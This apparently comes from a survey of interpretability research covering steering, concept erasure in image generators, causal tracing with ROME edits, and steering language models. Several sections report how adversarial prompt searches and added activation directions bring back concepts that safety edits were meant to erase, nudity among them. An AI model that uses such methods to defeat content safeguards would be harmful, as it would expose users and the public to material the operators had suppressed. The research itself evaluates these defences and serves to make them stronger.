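These checks are most convincing as evidence that an intervention has the intended effect. Trees disappear and dresses turn red, and where researchers included a random or mismatched control, it changed the image little. Images have their clearest advantage in testing specificity, because two images generated from the same noise, with and without the intervention, show everything that changed in the frame. The researcher still has to decide which changes were legitimate, and the result covers only the pictures tested.

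The evidence about how the generators work is mixed. The tree units and the faulty units were already active before the intervention, so switching them off shows that the generator was relying on them. Inserting objects gives less direct evidence, but Bau and colleagues at least used values that the units normally have. Xu and colleagues tried strengths of up to 1.5, and at a strength of 1 the added direction is as long as a typical activation vector. Adding a vector that large could turn a dress red through a mechanism that the generator doesn't normally use.

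Some features also have no appearance that a person could check, because they correspond to a position in the picture. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* points out that people can inspect images quickly and easily, but it also describes features that are active only in the corners of a picture or along its top edge. When Goodfire generated pictures from such features, the results were often uninterpretable or misleading.

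Disposition is harder to establish, as the failure to make doors appear in the sky suggests. Similarly, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found that a feature for anime style in FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion model, affected pictures from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". A feature can also keep its effect in a new setting but become less specific. When Xu and colleagues moved features from SANA-Sprint to the slower model behind it, the target gain for one typical SAE fell only from 0.032 to 0.029, while the change in the background rose from 0.157 to 0.235. The baseline's background change grew by the same proportion, so the slower model may magnify any edit of this kind.

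None of these experiments tests whether a generator has lost the ability to draw something. Shabalin and colleagues could remove only small details by steering against a feature, and even removing an entire object would show only that it was gone for one prompt and one starting noise. To show that a generator can no longer draw a tree, researchers would have to search for prompts and starting noise that still produce one.

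## Showing that a concept has been erased from an image generator

Companies that run image generators often want them to stop producing certain things, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a real person's face. Training a new model without the unwanted pictures is very expensive, so researchers edit the existing one by changing its weights or by changing its activations while it runs. They call this concept erasure. The strong form of the claim is that the edited model can no longer produce the concept at all.

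### How an SAE can suppress a concept

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAEs to erase objects and styles from Stable Diffusion. They ran the generator on 81,600 simple prompts, recorded its activations at one layer for objects and another for styles over all 50 steps of each run, and then trained one SAE for each layer. Both layers represent the picture as a 16 by 16 grid, with 1,280 numbers at each position.

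The next task was to find the features that belong to a concept, such as horses. Each feature $i$ received a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{with}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{with}}$ is the feature's average activation when the generator draws horses, and $\mu_i^{\text{without}}$ is the feature's average activation when the generator draws other things. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. A feature that accounts for 6% of the activity with horses and 0.5% without them scores 0.055. Most features score close to zero, and the method selected about two features per object on average.

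When the generator produces a new image, the SAE runs inside it at every step. Wherever a selected feature is more active than usual, the method multiplies its activation by a negative number and by the feature's average activation on the concept. If the negative number is −1 and the average is 2, an activation of 3 becomes −6, whereas ablation would set it to 0. The SAE then turns the edited features back into activations, which the generator uses to continue.

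Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. Its main measure, unlearning accuracy, is the share of pictures in which a classifier fails to recognise the concept named in the prompt. The method scored 96.76% for styles and 84.23% for objects. After the method removed an object, classifiers still recognised the other objects in 90.05% of pictures, but the requested style in only 76.78%.

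This procedure doesn't change the generator's weights, so whatever the generator learned about horses is still there, and removing the SAE restores the original model. The claim that the concept is absent can therefore be true only of the generator and the SAE together.

### Spoiled pictures that count as successes

A classifier will also fail to recognise a horse in a picture that is mostly a grey blob. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check for such damage, and found visible flaws in 57% of the pictures made with Cywiński and Deja's method, compared with 2% for the unedited generator. This is probably because the negative multiplier produces activations unlike any the generator normally computes. At a typical strength, 27.6% of the edited values fell outside their usual distribution.

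The judge model was a poor measure of the damage. In a sample of pictures from a related SAE method, 18 people found flaws in 90.7%, while the judge model flagged 39.5%. In pictures from the unedited generator, they found no flaws, while the judge model flagged 10%. Unlearning accuracy did not reflect the damage at all, although people saw it easily.

Cassano and colleagues then used the SAE only to locate the object, and replaced the activations there with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. The share of flawed pictures fell from 57% to 16.3%, while unlearning accuracy hardly changed. The erasure was no more thorough, however. When the researchers searched for prompts that would defeat the edit, unlearning accuracy fell from 83.7% to 34.2% for the original method and from 84.6% to 28.3% for the revised one. Cywiński and Deja had reported only a minimal drop in a test of this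 kind, so a single favourable result is weak evidence that an edit resists such prompts.

### Not shown and not known

Even if none of the pictures contains a horse, the model's weights may still hold what it would need to draw one.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* why a generator's pictures can't show whether a concept has been erased. After an edit meant to erase dogs, a model prompted for a dog typically draws something coherent that isn't a dog. The edit may have removed the model's underlying knowledge of dogs, which Lu and colleagues call destruction, or merely directed the model elsewhere, which they call avoidance. Both would produce the same picture, but researchers often take it as a sign of success because a generator also draws something coherent when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters.

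Researchers compared seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, all seven seemed to work, and a classifier found the erased concept in at most 4.4% of the pictures. When the researchers searched for other inputs that might still produce the concept, the rates ranged from 0.6% to 71.2%. One method's rate rose from 3.6% to 65.9% and another's only from 2.2% to 6.2%, a difference that did not show up in the pictures from ordinary prompts. Some methods that withstood this search failed a different test.

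The three most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Classifiers recognised those concepts in 52% to 60% of the pictures made after erasure with these methods, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four. Part of the resistance may therefore come from general harm to the model rather than from precise removal of the erased concept.

### An audit of 67 erasures

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for erased concepts by intervening on the edited model's activations. They paired six erasure methods with 13 concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. For each of the 78 pairs, they first checked that the original model drew the concept and that the edited model, with the same prompt and starting noise, did not. In about a fifth of the 15,600 cases, the edited model still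 drew it. Eleven pairs had too few usable cases left, so the audit covered the other 67.

A detector scored each picture from 0 to 1, and a picture counted only if its score passed a cut-off that the researchers had fixed before testing that concept. The cut-off was 0.6 for bicycles, because a motorcycle could score as high as 0.41, and 0.7 for trucks, because a car could score as high as 0.52.

The researchers then added directions to the edited model's activations without changing its weights or the prompt. They had derived these directions from the original model and tested them on kinds of scene not used to derive them. As a control, they added random directions of equal size. The table gives the average share of pictures that passed the cut-off.

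| Concept | Pairs | Original model | Edited model, directions from the original | Edited model, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Styles | 19 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Characters and logos | 20 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Nudity | 5 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| **All** | 67 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

These figures come from the more successful of two rules for choosing where in the model to intervene. The other rule gave an overall rate of about 0.2. Shi and colleagues call the main results exploratory because some earlier test results had influenced the design.

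They therefore ran a fresh test on one pair of concept and erasure method, with cats as the concept and everything fixed in advance. The concept returned in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen directions and in none with random directions. That is well below the rate in the main results, although the detector accepted only 21 of 48 pictures even from the original model. Three people who rated a sample of pictures from this pair found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 with the chosen directions and 1 of 20 with random ones. In a small trial on a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, with a breed of dog as the concept, the counts were nearly the same, at 11 of 48 with the chosen directions and 8 of 48 with random ones.

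A high detector score didn't always mean that the concept had returned. Some pictures contained cat fur but no cat, or a painter's texture without the still life that the prompt described. For one erasure of the painter Seurat, the detection rate fell from 0.94 to 0.19 when the researchers gave the detector "a pointillist painting" as another possible answer, because the intervention had mostly restored the dots.

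Even a perfect cat would not show that the edited model's own weights still contain the information needed to draw one, because the added direction carries information from the original model. In a side test, the researchers added a cat direction while the prompt asked for a dog, and a cat appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 for random directions. The edited model can evidently still draw cats when given the right signal, but Shi and colleagues say that the amount of information it retains remains unresolved. A useful comparison would be to add the same direction to a model trained without images of cats, but a separately trained model would probably arrange its activations differently, so the direction would mean nothing there.

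Failing to bring a concept back is not conclusive either. The audit's directions restored styles in 24% of pictures, while another kind of direction restored them in 37% in the same models. If the researchers had tested only the first kind, some styles would have looked more thoroughly erased than they were.

### What happens to similar faces

Erasure can also remove too much. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, attribute this to features that several concepts share. "Nudity" and "person" both use features for the human body, so switching off every feature active for nudity can damage ordinary pictures of people. They switch off only the features that no concept on a permitted list uses. This protects the permitted concepts but leaves in place whatever part of the unwanted concept the shared features represent.

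According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), most benchmarks measure how strongly a method erases a concept but do little to test similar concepts that should survive. Faces are a hard case because a generator may represent two footballers or two technology executives in much the same way. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026), Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues erased eight celebrities one at a time and checked four similar people for each. Their method adjusts activations in the part of the generator that processes the prompt. For each word, it measures how strongly the activations point towards the target person and subtracts at most that amount, so words whose activations don't point that way stay unchanged.

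A face-recognition network compared pictures from before and after the edit, made with the same prompt and starting noise. The average similarity was 0.160 for the erased person and 0.760 for the similar people, whose faces had also changed, though much less. These averages exclude the 20.8% of the erased person's pictures and 3.4% of the similar people's pictures in which the network found no face.

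The unedited generator was not very consistent either. Across three wordings of a prompt, its pictures of the same celebrity had a similarity of about 0.15 in the worst case and 0.66 in the best. If a generator never drew someone recognisably, a low score after the edit is weak evidence of erasure. Shivam and colleagues also warn that the directions for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi overlap more than most, so erasing one may still affect the other. The methods that erased the target more strongly did 12 to 22 times as much damage to other pictures.

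### Whether suppression is enough

When a model runs on a company's own servers, users can type prompts but can't reach the model's activations. The company might reasonably reply that it hardly matters what the weights contain if no prompt users are likely to type produces the concept. Shivam and colleagues designed their method for this setting and say that it does not protect against users who control the software.

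Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output. The company's reply gives up the claim of removal and keeps a claim of suppression: for prompts like those tested, on this version of the model, the concept appears in less than a stated share of pictures. Pictures can support that claim. If $n$ randomly chosen prompts produce no case, the highest rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence follows from

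$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector finds the erased concept in none of 1,000 pictures, the model probably produces it less than about 0.3% of the time, provided that the detector misses nothing. A service that makes 100,000 pictures from such prompts could still produce 300 unwanted ones. Rare behaviour in agents is hard to rule out for the same reason.

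The limit holds only for the kind of prompt the company sampled. On one standard set of prompts, Shivam and colleagues' method reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 17.80% to 0.47%. On four sets that other researchers wrote to defeat such protections, between 4.27% and 17.48% of pictures still contained nudity. A company whose users try to defeat the protection would have to quote the results from those four sets.

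The claim also covers only the version of the model that was tested. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that developers of erasure methods have given little attention to whether suppression survives later training, so a company that updates its generator would need to test it again.

For some purposes, suppression is the wrong goal. A person who asks a company to delete their data under European privacy law may not care what the model draws, although it is still disputed whether that right extends to trained models. Removal also doesn't guarantee suppression. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still produce something that looks like him, because generators combine what they have learned from other pictures.

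## Tracing where facts are stored, in text models and in image generators

Researchers have used causal tracing to look for facts in language models and for objects and styles in image generators. The method's steps are the same, but the output is a word in one case and a picture in the other. For a claim about mechanism, this makes the comparison the closest thing to a controlled experiment, though the models differ in other ways too.

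### Restoring one internal state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations.
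2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy in one state from the clean run, which is the set of activations at one layer and one word.

The effect of that state is the amount of the right answer that returns:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

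Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.01, and restoring one state raises it to 0.40. The effect of that state is 0.39.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the most influential early state, at layer 15 and the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word separately. At the last piece of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

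### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

They tested this idea by rewriting facts at the suspected location. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix $W$ in one MLP:

$$W' = W + ab^{\top}, \quad \text{chosen so that} \quad W'k = v$$

The vector $k$ is the pattern of activations that the subject produces, and $v$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris". The edit adds $(b^{\top}x)\,a$ to the layer's output for any activation $x$, and the method chooses $b$ to keep this addition small for other subjects.

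In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last piece of the subject's name and in the middle layers, roughly the location the trace had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

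But they had compared averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its trace is strong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the standard layer for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

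The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This is a slightly unfair test of tracing, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain within most layers. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It added the most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite a corrupted subject, which is nearly the same task as the tracing experiment.

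They don't conclude that the traces are wrong. A trace shows which states carry the information during a run, while an edit shows where a change can override it, and many layers may be able to override information supplied by other layers. A successful edit at the traced layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored there, since an edit at another layer would probably have succeeded too.

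More recent work has not settled how far to trust the traces. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but a method that edits a single layer needs a more stable answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that write by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, although two other ways of locating the facts in Dream agreed closely with the trace. Developers of editing methods still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) edits the seven adjacent layers with the largest combined tracing effect.

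### Edits that fail when the model has to use the fact

A model that gives the new answer to a reworded question may not have incorporated the new fact. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change as well. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions of this kind, which require the model to combine two to four facts.

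After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts. In 84.6% of cases it could recall every fact needed to answer a longer question, but it answered only 7.4% of those questions correctly. Even before editing, it had answered only 40.5% correctly. When prompted to reason step by step, it answered 39.5% correctly before editing and 19.9% after.

The edit had the effect the researchers measured, but the change mostly failed to carry over to questions that depended on the edited fact. A person reading the direct answers would have had no reason to suspect this. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a test that could help find the cause. It scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately, and distinguishes cases where the edited fact comes first from cases where it comes second.

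### The same method on Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a UNet, which uses those numbers to turn noise into a picture over many steps. For a prompt that asks for a house in the style of Van Gogh, they added noise to the numbers that represent "Van Gogh", and the style disappeared. They then restored one layer's output from the run without this added noise to see whether the style came back. If the layer was in the UNet, they restored its output at every step.

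A language model gives the probability of "Seattle" directly, but a picture has no such number, so the researchers used CLIP-Score, a program's rating of how well a picture matches a caption. They asked people to judge pictures from ten prompts for each kind of attribute, and used those judgements to set the score that counted as a return of the style. They left out viewpoint and the number of objects, because the unedited generator often got these wrong.

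In the UNet, many layers could restore an attribute, and different attributes depended on different layers. The first self-attention layer, which lets parts of the picture exchange information, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored anything, and only at the last token of the corrupted word. This layer is also the first to process that word, so restoring it may partly undo the damage before it spreads.

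Edits gave separate evidence that the layer matters. Changing its weights removed styles and objects, while similar edits to the self-attention layers in the other eleven blocks left the pictures largely unchanged. When the researchers edited the model to change the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the match with the old fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the match with the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

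This is the opposite of what Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J, where edits worked almost everywhere. However, the component that tracing identified in Stable Diffusion processes text, even though the model's output is an image. Hase and colleagues also tested whether differences in location between facts predict differences in editing success. The Stable Diffusion researchers could not run the same test between prompts, because every attribute had the same location.

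### Two methods that disagree about the same pictures

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single place where facts are stored in the text encoders of two newer generators, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They suggest that such a place appears only when a generator uses a single CLIP text encoder.

They therefore tried a different intervention. The UNet receives the prompt through its cross-attention layers, which normally all get the same one. They gave a few adjacent layers a different prompt, such as one asking for a painting with no mention of Van Gogh, and checked whether the style disappeared. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three controlled style and five others controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. For example, different layers controlled the British monarch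 and the American president. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from four generators, made with and without the change, and confirmed the expected difference in 92.58% of their judgements.

The cross-attention layers had appeared largely unimportant in the 2023 experiments. Those experiments restored one layer at a time, which tests whether a layer can bring back a style by itself. The 2024 method replaced the prompt for several layers together, which tests whether the style depends on them. If three layers each supply part of a style, restoring any one of them may have little effect, even though changing the prompt for all three removes the style.

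Seeing the pictures made it easier to tell whether Van Gogh's style was present. Viewers could confirm the results of both methods this way, but they still could not tell which layers stored the style. Text gave a more precise readout, because the probability of one word is exact and needs no cut-off. In both modalities, comparisons with other layers, other models or another kind of intervention exposed the weak claims.

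Causal tracing remains rare in models that combine text and pictures, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), and a list of important layers doesn't show how they work together. Work on newer image generators, which use transformers instead of a UNet, has moved towards other methods. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) identifies the blocks where a word most influences the picture, then gives those blocks a neutral prompt to see whether the knowledge disappears. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces chains of features through the generator and tests them by intervention. On sets of prompts labelled blind, editing these chains produced changes that steering a single feature could not.

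### A direction that only seems to carry the signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that an edit to GPT-2 Small can produce the right answer through a normally idle part of the model, as in the earlier example with three activations. They used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, but they replaced only the component along a single direction.

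A misleading direction of this kind has a disconnected part, which doesn't affect anything later in the model, and a dormant part, which the patch activates. MLPs have many disconnected dimensions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a strong effect after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers.

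They gave the model unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to the other person, so the right continuation is "Mary". They then searched for a direction the model uses to represent which name came first. The table compares a direction found in an MLP with one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The percentages show how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured on a logarithmic scale. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed.

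| What the researchers replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

Replacing all the MLP's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name, when it should have had a large effect if the MLP carried the signal. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so patching a single direction can also give a sound result.

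Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit's score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. ROME can therefore change an answer through a dormant route, whether or not the layer stores the fact, which helps explain why it works at so many layers.

Researchers disagree about how often this misleads them in practice. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a very small network, the distinction between the misleading direction and the real one can depend on the choice of axes, because a rotation can swap the two. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

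### Pushing a model into states it never reaches by itself

A dormant route is one case of a wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that ordinary interventions often produce activations that the model would not produce by itself. Suppose the natural activations for some concept fill a circle of radius 1. If a researcher combines the horizontal position of one natural activation, $(1, 0)$, with the vertical position of another, $(0, 1)$, the result is $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The researchers measured such shifts for three common methods, including SAE reconstruction.

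The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which may produce the expected answer or cause a change that the test doesn't measure. They reduced the shifts in a 7-billion-parameter language model by adding a penalty for unnatural activations, without making the intervention less accurate. But such a penalty treats harmless and pernicious shifts alike.

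Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test in which they knew which interventions had worked for the wrong reason. They planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. If an intervention succeeded with the pathways enabled and failed with them disabled, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

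On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successes did. Distance from the nearest natural activation therefore identified them worse than chance, with a score of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that search for an effective direction were especially likely to find the planted pathways. When individual units in the pathway left their normal range, 81% to 100% of these methods' successes on this task depended mainly on the pathway.

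Liu and Chen had more success by looking at what happened after the intervention. They forced the later units back into the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. When individual units had left their normal range, this test scored 0.82 or more at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. When every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

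In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring, because the check can miss unnatural combinations. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers searched for directions that controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, while excluding the direction most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of the successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. Without a planted pathway to switch off, the researchers could say only that these interventions may have worked through the wrong mechanism.

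## Steering a language model towards a concept

In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours with a single feature turned up, one that was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) had found the feature with an SAE of about 34 million entries, trained on activations from halfway through the model. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives examples of the model's responses. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (*Golden Gate Claude*) asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to match the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

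The demo is good evidence that the feature has an effect, because users could choose their own prompts and ordinary Claude doesn't keep bringing up the bridge. The bridge appeared in answers to most questions, including many unrelated to it, so the edit had a broad effect even if it was itself "a precise, surgical change", as Anthropic called it.

The demo is weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong essay, points out that Anthropic's judge model rated text at the feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. Anthropic named the feature after the texts that activated it most, and steered with it at ten times its highest natural value. The essay objects to naming the feature after what it does at such extremes.

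### Why one striking reply is weak evidence

In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre steered Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower to see whether the effect was easy to reproduce. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a steering strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the tower at 11, but steering had no obvious effect at 8. Anyone shown only the best reply to each prompt would think the method worked much more reliably than it did.

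To dlouapre, the business ideas generated at a strength of 8 seemed vaguely inspired by French food and culture. They may have been, but a reader who didn't know the target might not have noticed. To avoid this problem, raters have to judge steered and unsteered replies without knowing which is which.

A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so two replies to the same prompt can differ without any intervention. Researchers can use the same random numbers for both runs, as they do for pairs of pictures, but this helps less with text. Once one word differs, the model continues from a different text, and the replies may soon have little in common. A program can't then compare them word by word and treat every difference as a separate side effect, so researchers need to average over many replies.

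### Counting a word and grading the text

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured whether steering worked and how much it damaged the text. They steered four small language models towards ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" They counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared in the output. They chose these topics partly because a word is much easier to detect than something abstract such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users.

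A judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated each output for coherence, which covered grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. To compare methods fairly, the researchers also measured how much each one changed the activations:

$$\text{size of edit} = \frac{\|h' - h\|}{\|h\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the change is half as long as the original activation vector. As the edits grew, the success rate rose and then levelled off, but strong edits damaged the text. One SAE edit produced "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree", which is a success by the word count.

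The most successful interpretability methods used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer, translating them into scores for words. Bhalla and colleagues reversed this translation to push the activations towards a chosen word. When coherence stayed within one point of the unsteered average, the logit lens succeeded in about 50% of cases and a version with an extra trained step in about 60%. SAEs, probes and ordinary steering vectors did worse. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than any of these methods.

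The test probably favours the logit lens, because steering with it pushes the model towards the same word that the program counts. An SAE feature labelled "coffee" sometimes stood for beans, and the program would not count an output about beans. A keyword search could also count nonsense as a success. When the researchers steered towards religion and searched the outputs for religious keywords, one output claimed that a piano "is actually a Christian Muslim", which contains religious words but makes no sense.

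### How AxBench combines three scores

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a much larger set of concepts in *AxBench*. They used two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they drew ten ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection, and generated replies of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength using half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. This avoids a weakness of D-Scope's image tests, which used the same pictures for both steps.

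The judge model, GPT-4o mini, gave each reply three separate marks of 0, 1 or 2:

- **Concept:** whether the concept is absent, present but awkward, or well integrated.
- **Instruction:** whether the reply is related to what the user asked.
- **Fluency:** whether the text reads naturally.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

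If any mark is 0, the overall score is 0. In one example, Wu and colleagues steered a model with an SAE feature for "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" while asking about natural selection. The model wrote that natural selection had been "a resounding success" and praised the attendees. The judge gave this reply 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. A prompted reply that explained natural selection in cheerful language received 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

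The table compares each method's average steering score with how well it detects a concept in existing text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
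| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered replies received a 0 on one of the three scales. The average doesn't show which one, because a method that never mentions the concept can get the same overall score as a method that produces gibberish.

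Prompting was also far from perfect, averaging about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, even though another language model had written the prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) say in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison can seem unfair because these models were trained to follow instructions. Prompting is the relevant alternative for a company that wants control over its model, but random directions are a more useful comparison for a researcher who wants to know whether a feature affects a topic. A feature can outperform random directions and still steer less well than a prompt.

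dlouapre used the same three scales for the Eiffel Tower. With the simplest method, at its best strength, the average marks were about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for instruction and 1.0 for fluency. These look moderate, but the average overall score was only 0.45, so at least 55% of replies must have received a 0 somewhere. Fixing the feature at a set value, as Anthropic had done, worked better than adding its direction to the activations. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite in the Gemma models. The better method on one model may therefore be the worse one on another, which makes it hard to say why the bridge demo worked so well.

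### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

In the table above, the probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but the worst for steering towards them. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. One explanation, from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, is that some features mainly respond to words in the input, while others mainly promote words in the output, and few do both.

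They used the logit lens to list the 20 words most closely associated with each feature's direction. The input score is the share of the words that most activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the listed word that then ranked highest as the next word:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \quad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

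Here $p$ is the word's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the number of words in the model's vocabulary. A feature scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes one of its words almost certain to come next.

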